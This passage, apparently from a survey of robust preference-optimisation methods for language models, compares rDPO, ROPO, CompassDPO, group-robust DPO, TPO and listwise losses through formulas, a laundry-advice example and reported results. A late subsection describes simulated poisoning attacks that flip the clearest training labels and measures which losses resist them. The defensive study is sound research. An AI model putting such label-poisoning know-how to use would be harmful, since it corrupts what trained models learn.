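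All of this assumes that the trainer knows the flip rate. In the example with a true preference of 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2, rDPO learns

$$\sigma(m) = \frac{0.74 - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

Underestimating the error rate is much safer than overestimating it. An assumed rate of 0.1 gives 0.80, which is closer to the truth than DPO's 0.74. An assumed rate of 0.25 gives 0.98. At 0.26 or above, the formula gives 1 or more, which no finite margin can produce, so the margin grows until training stops.

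The labels on one comparison are not enough to determine the flip rate either. A recorded split of 64 to 36 could come from a true split of 73 to 27 with a fifth of the labels flipped, or from a true split of 64 to 36 with none flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation. This can find a setting that performs well, but it gives little information about the true rate, because the usual measure, preference accuracy, depends only on the sign of the margin, while the assumed rate mostly affects the margin's size.

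### ROPO: a flatter loss and a filter

Liang and colleagues wanted a method that does not require a flip rate. They point out that rDPO is immune to flips only if $\varepsilon$ exactly matches the true flip rate, and cDPO only at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. At that value, however, cDPO's target margin is zero, so the model learns nothing.

ROPO adds to the DPO loss a term equal to the probability that the model gives to the opposite label:

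$$\ell_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\Big[\ell(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\Big].$$

The added term inside the brackets never exceeds $\alpha$, however wrong the label looks, and its slope approaches zero at large negative margins. With $\alpha = 14$, as in the main experiments, a pair with a margin near zero gets a correction of strength 1. The correct label "A over D" gets a correction of strength 0.07 and the flipped label gets 0.31, a ratio of about 5, compared with 55 for DPO.

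Training on the added term alone teaches the model to give the majority's choice a probability of 1, with or without flips, as long as the flip rate is below 1/2. Dr. DPO also exaggerates the majority's preference at its default setting, because it too rewards the average of $\sigma(m)$. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly to avoid discrimination against minorities, but this preserves little of the minority's share. At $\alpha = 14$, a genuine split of 73 to 27 between laundry answers A and B becomes a learned preference of 96 per cent for A.

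The new loss also makes mislabelled pairs easier to find. ROPO alternates between training the model and discarding the pairs with the highest losses, a fifth of the data in the main experiments. Liang and colleagues show that, with 30 per cent of labels flipped and true preferences of 60 per cent, DPO reliably gives a flipped pair a higher loss than a correct one only once the model is within 4 percentage points of its final probabilities. With the added term, the model can be up to 50 points away. In a test with Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries, flipped pairs made up about 34 per cent of the highest-loss fifth under DPO and 60 per cent under ROPO, so two in five of the pairs ROPO discarded had correct labels.

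ROPO still uses the discarded prompts by having the model write new responses to them. It pairs each new response with each of the two old ones, labels the old one as better, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss. This labelling rule is crude because it can rank a discarded answer that recommends a hot iron above a new one that correctly recommends cold water.

The filter formally belongs with Dr. DPO at the dataset level because it selects among recorded pairs. It also shares Dr. DPO's weakness, and may discard correct labels from a small group such as the silk owners.

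### When the model writes the pairs

So far the pairs have come from a finished dataset. In online training, the current model writes two responses to each prompt, a labeller picks one, and the model learns from the choice before writing more. The damage from a labeller's bias towards long answers can then compound, because the model learns to write longer answers and the labeller next chooses among those.

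Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, add a worst case over the labeller to SAIL, a 2024 method for online training. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied tilted losses.) SAIL's loss is the DPO loss averaged over pairs that the current model generates. Its gradient has an extra term, because changing the model also changes which pairs it writes. The adversary may raise or lower the labeller's probability of preferring the first response by up to $\rho$, separately for every comparison. The calculation is the one behind the worst-case pair loss, and it gives

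$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAIL}} + \rho\,\mathbb{E}\,|m|.$$

The penalty applies to both positive and negative margins because the set is centred on a probabilistic labeller. A recorded label puts all the probability on one response, so the adversary can only shift probability to the other.

The formula is exact for any model with well-defined response probabilities, but it holds only when the radius $\rho$ is smaller than the labeller's probability of making the less likely choice. If a labeller picks A over D with probability 0.98, $\rho$ is limited to about 0.02, so clearer comparisons allow less protection.

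Li and colleagues call the penalty a measure of sensitivity, since it is large when changing the labels would change the loss a lot. In online training, it can be small either because the model has stayed close to the reference or because the model has collapsed onto one response. In their example with one prompt and two responses that start out equally likely, the penalty equals $2|\theta|\,\sigma(\theta)\,\sigma(-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the difference in log-ratio between the two responses. This is 0.39 at $\theta = 1$, 0.42 at 2 and 0.14 at 4. It falls again because a model that nearly always gives the same response rarely generates two different ones to compare.

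They use the example to show that the penalty is not convex, which rules out a guarantee of reaching the best solution. Their theorem instead guarantees that the output is close to a point where the robust loss is almost flat, which may not be its lowest point. To bring the expected squared slope of a smoothed version of the loss below a tolerance $t$, the algorithm needs on the order of $1/t^2$ labelled pairs, up to logarithmic factors. Because the tolerance applies to the squared slope, halving the slope takes about sixteen times as many pairs. The theorem assumes a log-linear model, a finite set of responses, bounded parameters and a smooth SAIL loss.

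Li and colleagues tested the method on a small synthetic problem. Each prompt had 12 fixed responses, and the trained model was a log-linear one with seven features. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, supplied only the candidate responses and the reference probabilities, and nobody fine-tuned it. The labeller's probabilities were off by up to 5, 7.5 or 10 percentage points, in favour of more redundant responses when those were the worse ones. The results at 7.5 points, averaged over ten runs, were:

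| Method | Loss with an ideal labeller | Loss with the worst labeller | Average size of the log-ratio difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.4928 |
| Robust SAIL | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.0025 |
| SAIL with a tuned KL penalty | 0.6930 | 0.6933 | 0.0385 |

Robust SAIL had the lower worst-case loss in all ten runs at every error level, but it achieved this by learning almost nothing. Its loss ended up almost exactly at $\log 2$, or 0.6931, which is the loss of a model with no preferences. The KL penalty, which holds the model near the reference, did almost as well. When Li and colleagues instead chose the largest radius that lowered true reward by at most 0.001, it was a fortieth of the labeller's actual error. The experiment confirms that the penalty reduces sensitivity, but it doesn't show whether the method helps a language model.

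### The first experiments with rDPO and ROPO

The original rDPO experiment suited the method well. Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2-large write four continuations of each film review opening, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards. They removed pairs with similar rewards, keeping only those that differed by more than 0.1, and flipped 40 per cent of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, rDPO's average reward was 0.99, the same as for DPO on clean data. SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, averaged 0.90, followed by DPO at 0.88, cDPO at 0.83 and IPO at 0.82.

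They also applied the corrections to a separate reward model and then trained with PPO. The average reward was 0.78 with no correction, 0.87 with smoothed labels and 0.94 with the unbiased loss, against 0.99 on clean data. Smoothing helped here, although it had hurt in the DPO version.

Nobody knew the true flip rate in the Anthropic HH dialogues, so the researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51 per cent, DPO by 46 and cDPO by 39.

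Liang and colleagues tested ROPO on three datasets with two 7-billion-parameter models, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives win rates in per cent for two of the six combinations. The win rates are against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on UltraFeedback and against the dataset's preferred summaries on the Reddit data.

| Method | Mistral, UltraFeedback: 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | Llama-2, Reddit: 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
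|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 |
| cDPO | 76.3 | 63.6 | 58.9 | 52.2 | 47.4 | 43.0 |
| rDPO | 87.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 54.8 | 49.0 | 46.0 |
| ROPO | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

In all six combinations, rDPO did worse than DPO when no flips were added and better when 40 per cent of labels were flipped, as one would expect of a correction that reduces performance when few labels are wrong. cDPO was less predictable. With 40 per cent flipped, it beat DPO in all three Llama-2 runs but did worse in all three Mistral runs.

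ROPO ranked first in every comparison, but with Llama-2 it already led DPO by 22 points on the Reddit summaries before any labels were flipped. Liang and colleagues infer that the original data contain a lot of noise, though ROPO's filtering and newly written responses could also help for other reasons.

In a test of Mistral on UltraFeedback with 40 per cent of the preference labels flipped, replacing DPO's loss with the new one raised the score from 82.7 to 86.3. Adding filtering raised it to 88.1, and adding the new responses lowered it slightly to 87.7. The paper calls filtering the most effective part, but the new loss made the larger difference in this test.

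Longer training widened ROPO's lead over DPO. For Mistral on the Reddit summaries with a fifth of the labels flipped, ROPO led by 12 points after one pass through the data and by 29 after three. DPO's win rate fell from 56.8 to 48.6 per cent over those passes, which is consistent with the model gradually memorising the flipped labels.

### The CompassDPO comparison

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these losses on safety data and introduces its own method. For pairs whose labels conflict strongly with the model's own ranking, the method mixes in the loss on the opposite label with a weight $w$, which by the margin identity gives $\ell(m) + wm$. This is cDPO with a separate rate for each pair. The rate is zero for most pairs and for the first 30 per cent of training, and it averages at most 0.3 across a batch. CompassDPO thus keeps cDPO's reduction of the loss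 at negative margins, while the worst-case pair loss keeps its increase at positive margins. A second step partly caps the highest losses in each batch, and it contributed more than the first when the two were tested separately.

The flip experiment used Pythia 2.8B and about 27,000 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with labels for the safer response. Liu and colleagues flipped up to 30 per cent of these labels and evaluated the models on clean test data. GPT-4.1 mini judged the win rate. A safety classifier, MD-Judge, measured the share of unsafe responses, for which lower is better. All figures are percentages:

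| Method | Win rate, 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | Unsafe, 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| cDPO | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 | 60.3 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| IPO | 45.3 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 42.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 65.9 | 68.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 17.0 | 19.9 | 24.6 | 32.0 |
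| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 13.0 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

Liu and colleagues write that cDPO and rDPO slow the decline. The table supports this for rDPO's unsafe share, which rose by 8 points, compared with 12 for DPO. cDPO's rose by 11, and it produced more unsafe responses than DPO at every flip rate. DPO's win rate fell by 2.4 points between no flips and 30 per cent flipped, less than any other method's, but it was not far above the untrained model's to begin with. The untrained model had a win rate of 40.2 per cent and an unsafe share of 73.3 per cent, and DPO with 30 per cent flipped barely improved on it.

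Dr. DPO and CompassDPO are far ahead, but they already had most of that lead before any labels were flipped, so resistance to the added flips cannot explain that part. CompassDPO's lead over Dr. DPO is smaller, and the researchers examined its settings on the same model and test data, which may have favoured it. The table has no error bars.

Their results on larger models, without added flips, suggest another explanation for some of these differences. With Llama-3-8B, the unsafe share was 38 per cent for cDPO, 27 for DPO and 7 for rDPO. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B gave the same order. Of the three losses, cDPO also pushes the margin up least and rDPO most. When one response is plainly safer, a larger margin may produce a safer model whether or not any labels are wrong. A fair test of rDPO's noise correction would therefore compare it with a DPO run tuned to reach similar margins.

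None of these experiments tests the worst-case pair loss on its own. Its finite target makes it resemble cDPO on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, so cDPO's weak results on safety data are a reason to be cautious about large radii.

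## Group weights, prompts and labels together: group-robust DPO and TPO

Professional launderers and people washing clothes at home may each label their own pairs correctly and still prefer different answers. If the dataset records which group each label came from, a developer can track each group's loss separately. Group-robust DPO then gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. TPO limits how far the group weights can move, and adds a worst case over prompts and another over labels.

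### The worst-served group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced group-robust DPO in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They call it GRPO, a name it shares with an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm. The groups can be countries, teams or demographic groups, or topics such as maths and physics. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average DPO loss on the pairs from group $g$, the objective is

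$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{\omega} \sum_g \omega_g L_g(\theta).$$

The weights $\omega_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the adversary maximises the weighted average by putting all the weight on the largest term. The ambiguity set contains every possible mix of the groups, so it has no radius to choose, and a group's share of the data does not affect the objective.

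Suppose people at home supply nine tenths of the laundry labels and have an average loss of 0.4, while professional launderers supply the rest and have an average loss of 0.9. A change to the model cuts the launderers' loss to 0.8 but raises the home group's to 0.45. The change is worse by DPO's measure, because the average loss over all labels rises from 0.45 to 0.485, but better by the group-robust measure, because the worst-group loss falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

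The method also adds the group's name to the prompt, so the model can give launderers and people at home different answers to the same question. A model with enough flexibility and data could then fit every group perfectly, and the group weights would make no difference. They matter because the groups share the model's parameters, and data and training time are limited.

To solve the problem, Ramesh and colleagues alternate between the weights and the model. Each step draws one pair at random, so a group with a share $\alpha_g$ of the data comes up with probability $\alpha_g$. If the pair has a loss of $\ell$, the algorithm multiplies the group's weight by

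$$\exp\!\big(\eta\,\ell/\alpha_g\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the model with the pair's gradient multiplied by $\omega_g/\alpha_g$. Dividing by $\alpha_g$ compensates small groups for coming up less often.

The weights depend on accumulated losses, so a group keeps gaining weight as long as its loss is the highest. Starting from equal weights, with $\eta = 0.01$ and losses that stayed at 0.9 for the launderers and 0.4 for the other group, the launderers would have about 88 per cent of the weight after 400 steps. In practice their loss should fall as their weight grows, and the weights settle when the two groups' losses are equal.

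If one averages the parameters of a log-linear model over $T$ steps, the expected gap between its worst-group loss and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The bound on this gap also depends on the smallest group's share of the data, so a dataset whose smallest group supplies 1 per cent of the pairs needs ten times as many steps to reach the same bound as one whose smallest group supplies 10 per cent.

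### Two artificial groups and five countries

The first experiments used a log-linear model and 300 artificial comparisons from two groups. When the groups differed only in size, with an 80 to 20 split, the robust methods were only slightly better than weighting each pair by the inverse of its group's size. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, the inverse-size weights had no effect, and the robust methods had a lower worst-group loss.

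Ramesh and colleagues also tested a version based on IPO, which trains the difference between the two responses' log-ratios towards a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$. With some choices of features, this version overfitted and chose worse actions for the worst-off group than ordinary IPO did.

The language model experiment also used the IPO version, so it does not test group-robust DPO itself. The data came from GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered multiple-choice survey questions. The researchers used 572 questions for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. For each country and question, they labelled the most popular option as better than another option chosen at random. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on prompts that named the country.

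Over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and a higher accuracy than ordinary IPO in the worst-off country, and it narrowed the gap between countries. Its weights rose for the two of the five groups that the model had handled worst before preference training. If the groups follow the paper's order of countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data of the five and Egypt has nearly as much as Nigeria, so giving extra weight to small groups would not have helped them.

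The evidence is thin. The researchers kept a tenth of the questions for testing, about 57 for Egypt and 71 for Japan, so a single question changes a country's accuracy by more than a percentage point. They also lowered the learning rate for ordinary IPO when the average group loss stopped improving, but for the robust version when the worst group's loss stopped improving. This difference may explain part of the robust version's advantage in the worst-off country.

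### What group weights leave out

A developer needs to know the groups in advance, and because the prompt names the group, the model needs that information from its users as well. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little when the groups are balanced and equally difficult, and that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance. For the second problem they suggest replacing the weights with

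$$(1-\chi)\,\mu_g + \chi\,\omega_g,$$

where the developer fixes $\mu_g$ in advance and $\chi$ sets the degree of caution. If $\mu_g$ is the group's share of the data and $\chi = 0.2$, the launderers' weight can rise from 10 per cent to at most 28. The paper leaves the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

The method also assumes that each group's labels are correct, which is a harder problem. Suppose both groups compare only A (blotting) with D (the hot iron), and nearly everyone in both groups prefers A. People at home label carefully, and the lowest possible loss on their labels is 0.09. The launderers label in a hurry and flip a fifth of their labels, which raises their lowest possible loss to 0.52. Even the best possible model then appears to serve the launderers badly, so their weight keeps growing. The same thing happens to a group whose members honestly disagree.

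The training pairs in the survey experiment omit disagreement within each country. If 55 per cent of Egyptians chose one option, the pair records only that this option is better, although the survey contains the full percentages. Group weights protect Egypt's majority view from being outweighed by Japan's, but they don't protect the views of the other 45 per cent of Egyptians.

### Three budgets instead of one

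Jian and Yang designed TPO to cover changes inside groups as well as between them. Its adversary has a separate budget for each of three factors in the product that describes a preference dataset: the group shares, the prompts within each group, and the label on each pair. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \;\max_{\omega}\; \sum_g \omega_g \;\max_{Q_g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_g}\Big[\ell(m) + \rho^S \max(m, 0)\Big].$$

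The expression in brackets is the worst-case pair loss from the previous section. Outside the brackets, the adversary picks a prompt distribution $Q_g$ inside a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho^X$, then group weights within total variation distance $\rho^\omega$ of the training shares. The response pairs stay fixed.

Mathematicians call such a set rectangular because each choice can vary within its own limits regardless of the others. Total-variation DPO gives its adversary a single budget for everything. In the earlier example of ten pairs, the adversary used that budget on an unlucky cotton label and left silk's share unchanged. In TPO, changing labels doesn't reduce the budget for groups. This makes TPO more pessimistic, because its adversary uses all three budgets in full at the same time.

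The three radii play the following roles (the values are those that Jian and Yang tried in their main experiments):

| Radius | What it limits | Values tried | Effect on the laundry data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho^\omega$ | The total weight that can move between groups | 0.01 to 0.2 | At 0.1, a silk group can grow from 10 to 20 per cent |
| $\rho^X$ | How far the embeddings of a prompt can move | 0.0001 to 0.01 | A question about cotton can drift slightly towards silk |
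| $\rho^S$ | The probability that a label is wrong | 0.001 to 0.2 | At 0.1, training stops widening the gap between A and B at a margin of 2.2 |

Setting $\rho^X$ and $\rho^S$ to zero and making $\rho^\omega$ large enough gives the group-robust objective of Ramesh and colleagues.

### One training step

At each step, TPO draws a small batch of pairs from every group and does three things.

For each pair, the algorithm perturbs the prompt. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the prompt's embeddings and moves them a small step in the direction that raises the loss. The embeddings of the two responses stay the same. The trained model and the reference model then score both responses to the altered prompt.

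The division into levels hides how this interacts with the label budget. As the margin grows, the worst-case pair loss falls until the margin reaches its target, then rises. The most harmful prompt therefore makes the model less sure of the recorded label when the margin is below the target, and more sure when it is above.

**The algorithm updates the group weights.** It averages the losses on the altered prompts within each group, then multiplies that group's weight by the exponential of the step size times the average loss. If the new weights are further than $\rho^\omega$ from the groups' shares of the training data, it moves them back to the edge of the permitted set.

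Suppose cotton makes up 90 per cent of the data and has a loss of 0.4, while silk makes up 10 per cent and has a loss of 1.2. With a step size of 0.1, silk's weight rises to 10.7 per cent after one step. If the losses did not change, it would reach 20 per cent on the eleventh step. A radius of 0.1 would cap it there, while under group-robust DPO it would keep rising.

**The algorithm updates the model** by taking an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss while holding the altered prompts and the group weights fixed.

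In a test with a one-billion-parameter model, group weights added about 3.5 minutes to DPO's training time, perturbing the prompts added another ten minutes, and the label penalty added about one minute.

### Where the algorithm departs from the theory

The exact solution penalises the adversary for moving prompts, with weight $\gamma$, and adjusts $\gamma$ until the adversary has moved them as far as the Wasserstein ball allows. Doing this at every step would take too much computation, so Jian and Yang fix $\gamma$ and limit how far each prompt can move. The Wasserstein ball limits only the average movement, so in theory the adversary could leave most prompts alone and move a few a long way. The algorithm's per-prompt limit rules this out.

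The experiments also take only one gradient step to find each perturbation. The penalty for moving is proportional to the squared distance from the original prompt, so its slope is zero at the starting point and $\gamma$ has no effect on that step. The step is 0.001 times as long as the gradient, up to a limit of $\sqrt{2\rho^X}$. At the largest radius tried, the limit is 0.14, which matters only if the gradient is longer than 141. The step size may therefore control the perturbation more than the radius does for most of the range. This would explain why accuracy in the paper's sensitivity test improved as $\rho^X$ rose from very small values and then quickly levelled off.

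TPO also makes an approximation by keeping the original responses and label when it alters a prompt. If a question about cotton drifts towards silk, a model would normally write different responses, and annotators might prefer the dry cleaner (C) to soaking the shirt (A). TPO would still train on A as better than C. A small perturbation does little harm, but a large one would teach the model to treat silk like cotton. As with WDPO, the altered embeddings may also not correspond to any real sentence, which Jian and Yang list as a limitation.

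They prove that the parameters learned from finite data approach those learned from unlimited data, with an error of order $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of pairs in the smallest group. The original WDPO theorem gives the same rate. The proof assumes a log-linear model and exact solutions to the adversary's problems, so it does not cover the approximate algorithm they ran.

### Results when the data shift

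For the main experiment, Jian and Yang adapted the test with anger and fear scores that Xu and colleagues had used for WDPO. A model wrote eight continuations of each text's opening, and each training pair compared the highest-scoring continuation with the lowest, using a score that weighted anger at 0.2 and fear at 0.8. The dataset has no natural groups, so Jian and Yang used an algorithm to sort the examples into six clusters of similar texts.

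They then built four test sets with different shifts:

- The group test made the six clusters equally common. In training their shares ran from 40 per cent down to 3.
- The prompt test replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym, from a list of six words such as "happy" and "afraid".
- The preference test reversed the weights to 0.8 on anger and 0.2 on fear.
- The combined test applied all three changes.

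The table gives preference accuracy on the combined test, in per cent. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy among the six clusters. All figures are averages of three runs.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B: average | Qwen2.5-0.5B: worst | LLaMA-3.2-1B: average | LLaMA-3.2-1B: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.6 | 76.4 | 87.4 | 82.6 |
| Dr. DPO | 81.3 | 75.2 | 85.5 | 79.1 |
| WDPO | 84.2 | 78.8 | 86.7 | 81.2 |
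| TPO, groups only | 82.1 | 76.1 | 87.5 | 82.9 |
| TPO, prompts only | 84.4 | 79.7 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| TPO, labels only | 83.2 | 76.1 | 87.9 | 82.6 |
| TPO | 85.3 | 79.9 | 88.3 | 83.2 |

TPO ranks first in every column. WDPO is better than DPO on Qwen but worse on LLaMA, and Dr. DPO is worse than DPO on both. Dr. DPO's result is unsurprising because the method reduces the weight of pairs that look mislabelled, and these training labels came straight from the classifier with no added errors.

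Jian and Yang conclude that the three levels complement each other. For Qwen, the prompt component alone seems to provide most of the gain. Full TPO beats the prompts-only version by 0.9 points on average accuracy and by 0.3 points on the worst cluster, where TPO's standard deviation across three runs was 1.8 points. For LLaMA, the labels-only version had the highest average accuracy of the three single-component versions, and the groups-only version had the highest worst-cluster accuracy. The paper does not report accuracy for any pair of components, so we cannot tell whether the full method needs all three.

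The single-component versions did not always do best on their matching tests, as they should have if each component protected against its own kind of shift. With Qwen, the prompts-only version scored 85.0 per cent on the preference test and the labels-only version 83.3. On the group test, all three had nearly the same average, but the prompts-only version reached 80.4 per cent on the worst cluster and the groups-only version 76.8. With LLaMA, the labels-only version beat the groups-only version by 0.4 points on the group test and the prompts-only version by 0.3 points on the prompt test.

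One possible explanation is that the components act as general regularisers, which stop the model from fitting the training data too closely whatever the test looks like. In that case TPO should also help when nothing shifts. Including two larger models that the researchers tested later, the average accuracies are:

| Model | No shift: DPO | No shift: TPO | Gain | Combined shift: DPO | Combined shift: TPO | Gain |
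|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 86.9 | 87.0 | 0.1 | 82.6 | 85.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.6 | 79.7 | 1.1 | 76.9 | 80.1 | 3.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 88.8 | 90.6 | 1.8 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 0.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 85.2 | 90.6 | 5.3 | 83.4 | 88.7 | 5.2 |

TPO helps the Qwen models more when the data shift, which is consistent with it improving robustness. But the LLaMA models gain at least as much without a shift. TPO also has more settings to tune than DPO. A full search over the listed values would cover 640 combinations, and the researchers chose among settings by accuracy on unshifted data. That selection could produce some gain without any improvement in robustness.

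The constructed shifts are also mild. Reversing the weights on anger and fear lowered DPO's accuracy with LLaMA by less than two points, so most pairs must have kept the same winner. If the researchers rebuilt the test pairs with the new weights, the responses changed as well, which TPO's ambiguity set does not allow for. The group shift is the largest of the three relative to its radius. Making the clusters equally common moves 32 per cent of the weight, but the largest group radius tried was 0.2, so the test mix lay outside the ambiguity set in every run. For the same reason, no row in the results represents group-robust DPO at full strength.

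These experiments support the claim that TPO is a good way to train small models on this dataset. They provide little evidence about real populations, because the clusters are groups of similar texts and the labels don't come from people's preferences.

Jian and Yang also trained LLaMA-3.2-1B on UltraFeedback, using the dataset's own categories as groups, and evaluated it on the same six leaderboard benchmarks used to test WDPO and KLDPO. The average scores were close. Dr. DPO, the weakest method on the emotion data, scored highest at 28.95, while TPO scored 28.77, DPO 28.30 and WDPO 28.00. At eight billion parameters, TPO raised the instruction-following score from 75.4 to as much as 79.6 and changed most of the other scores by less than a point.

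### Poisoned labels

In a separate experiment, Jian and Yang switched off TPO's group and prompt components to test the worst-case pair loss on its own. They reversed between 10 and 40 per cent of the training labels in the emotion data, trained LLaMA-3.2-1B, and measured its accuracy on clean labels. They chose which pairs to reverse either at random or, to simulate an attacker, by taking those with the largest difference in reward.

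Under random flips, rDPO did best, as its design would suggest. TPO was generally better than DPO and close to Dr. DPO. When the attacker flipped the clearest pairs, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates, but TPO did best at high ones.

The change of order is plausible. A few reversed pairs contradict many similar correct ones, so the model gives their labels low probability and Dr. DPO reduces their weight. Once the attacker has reversed most of the clear cases, the wrong labels are consistent with one another, and Dr. DPO begins to preserve their weight. rDPO assumes that every pair is equally likely to be wrong, which is false under this attack. The worst-case pair loss does not assume a particular pattern of errors, and its finite target margin limits how far a reversed label can push the model. Jian and Yang likewise suggest that the penalty on large margins helped, although they do not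 test that explanation separately.

The researchers chose every method's settings using clean validation labels, which a real victim of poisoning would not have. For rDPO, they tried assumed flip rates of only 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, so at the highest poisoning level it was correcting for at most half of the errors. It still performed best under random flips, which agrees with the earlier calculation that underestimating the error rate is much safer than overestimating it.

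## What changes when the label is a ranking of several responses

A single mistake in ranking the four laundry answers can reverse several of the six comparisons at once. The pairwise methods were not designed for such linked errors. Some still work on lists, but others fail or need far more information than a developer is likely to have.

### Where ranked lists come from

Ranking several responses to one prompt takes less time per comparison than reading a new prompt for every pair. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, give this as a reason human preferences can come as ranked lists. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues behind CompassDPO.) One of their datasets, OpenAssistant, contains human rankings, from which they used about 2,600 training prompts with exactly three ranked responses each.

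AI models label many of the other lists. Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024) report in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* that models such as GPT-4 scored the four responses to each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts. Sorting the scores gives a ranking. Liu and colleagues built lists for two other datasets by sampling eight responses to each prompt, using a reward model to compare every pair, and scoring each response by its average probability of winning.

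Sorting scores can introduce errors of its own. If responses B and C are tied, it still puts one of them first.

### Four ways to train on a list

A developer can reduce a ranking to one pair, to several pairs, or not at all. Suppose the label is A, B, C, D and the model's implicit scores are 2, 1, 0 and −2, as before:

| Use of the list | What the loss contains | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A–D | 0.02 |
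| Best against each of the others | A–B, A–C, A–D | 0.46 |
| All pairs | All six pairs | 0.95 |
| Whole list (Plackett–Luce) | Three successive choices | 0.90 |

LiPO-λ, the method that Liu and colleagues recommend, uses all the pairs but weights them unequally. The weight of a pair depends on how much swapping its two responses would change discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a measure of search-engine quality that gives most credit for good results near the top. If $\psi_i$ is a response's quality score and $\tau_i$ its position in the model's current order, the weight is

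$$\big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \times \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|.$$

If laundry answers A, B, C and D have quality scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, the A–D pair gets about 5 times the weight of A–B and 19 times that of C–D. Equal weights and the Plackett–Luce loss both ignore how far apart the scores are.

The table compares the three approaches by win rate, in per cent. The first three rows come from Liu and colleagues, who used PaLM 2 as the judge, and the last two from Zhou and colleagues, who used GPT-4. The OpenAssistant lists have three responses each, and the other lists have eight.

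| Data and model | All pairs, equal weights | Plackett–Luce | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, T5-large | 67.1 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| Anthropic HH, T5-large | 44.8 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| OpenAssistant, T5-large | 25.5 | 23.5 | 27.1 |
| Anthropic HH, Qwen1.5-0.5B | 33.9 | 35.7 | 35.6 |
| Anthropic HH, Qwen1.5-1.8B | 56.2 | 55.1 | 63.0 |

Plackett–Luce has a visible lead over equally weighted pairs only in the fourth row, where its reported margin of error is 6.6 points. Using more than one comparison per prompt seems to help, since ordinary DPO scored 28.3 and 47.6 per cent in the two Qwen tests. Human raters also preferred LiPO-λ, choosing its summary 40 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for all pairs and 16 per cent for Plackett–Luce.

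*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRO, which uses the same successive choices as Plackett–Luce. PRO scores a response by its average log-probability per word-piece and adds a term that trains directly on the best response. On the original HH pairs, PRO's average reward was 55.4, against 52.8 for DPO. Adding a third response from ChatGPT raised PRO's reward to 68.0 and DPO's to 64.1. When the third response came from Alpaca, a weaker model, DPO scored slightly higher, with 59.3 against 58.7 for PRO.

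Longer lists generally improved PRO, especially when the extra responses were good or varied. But removing every choice after the first lowered its reward by only 0.6 points on the Alpaca lists and 0.2 on the ChatGPT lists, so most of the benefit came from learning which response was best. Song and colleagues also re-sorted the extended lists with a reward model, so the model's mistakes could override the original human labels.

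A third approach trains on a smooth approximation of the ranking metric. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, approximate normalised DCG, which is DCG divided by its value for the best possible order. They argue that the Bradley–Terry model does not guarantee an accurate ranking of a whole list, and report better results than existing pairwise and listwise methods. The first version of their paper, *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (2024), also compared ways of splitting lists into pairs. Pairing the best response with several others worked better than pairing it only with the worst, but including all the remaining pairs added little.

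These results support using several responses per prompt, but give much weaker support for the Plackett–Luce loss. None of the comparisons used deliberately corrupted rankings.

### One mistake, several wrong pairs

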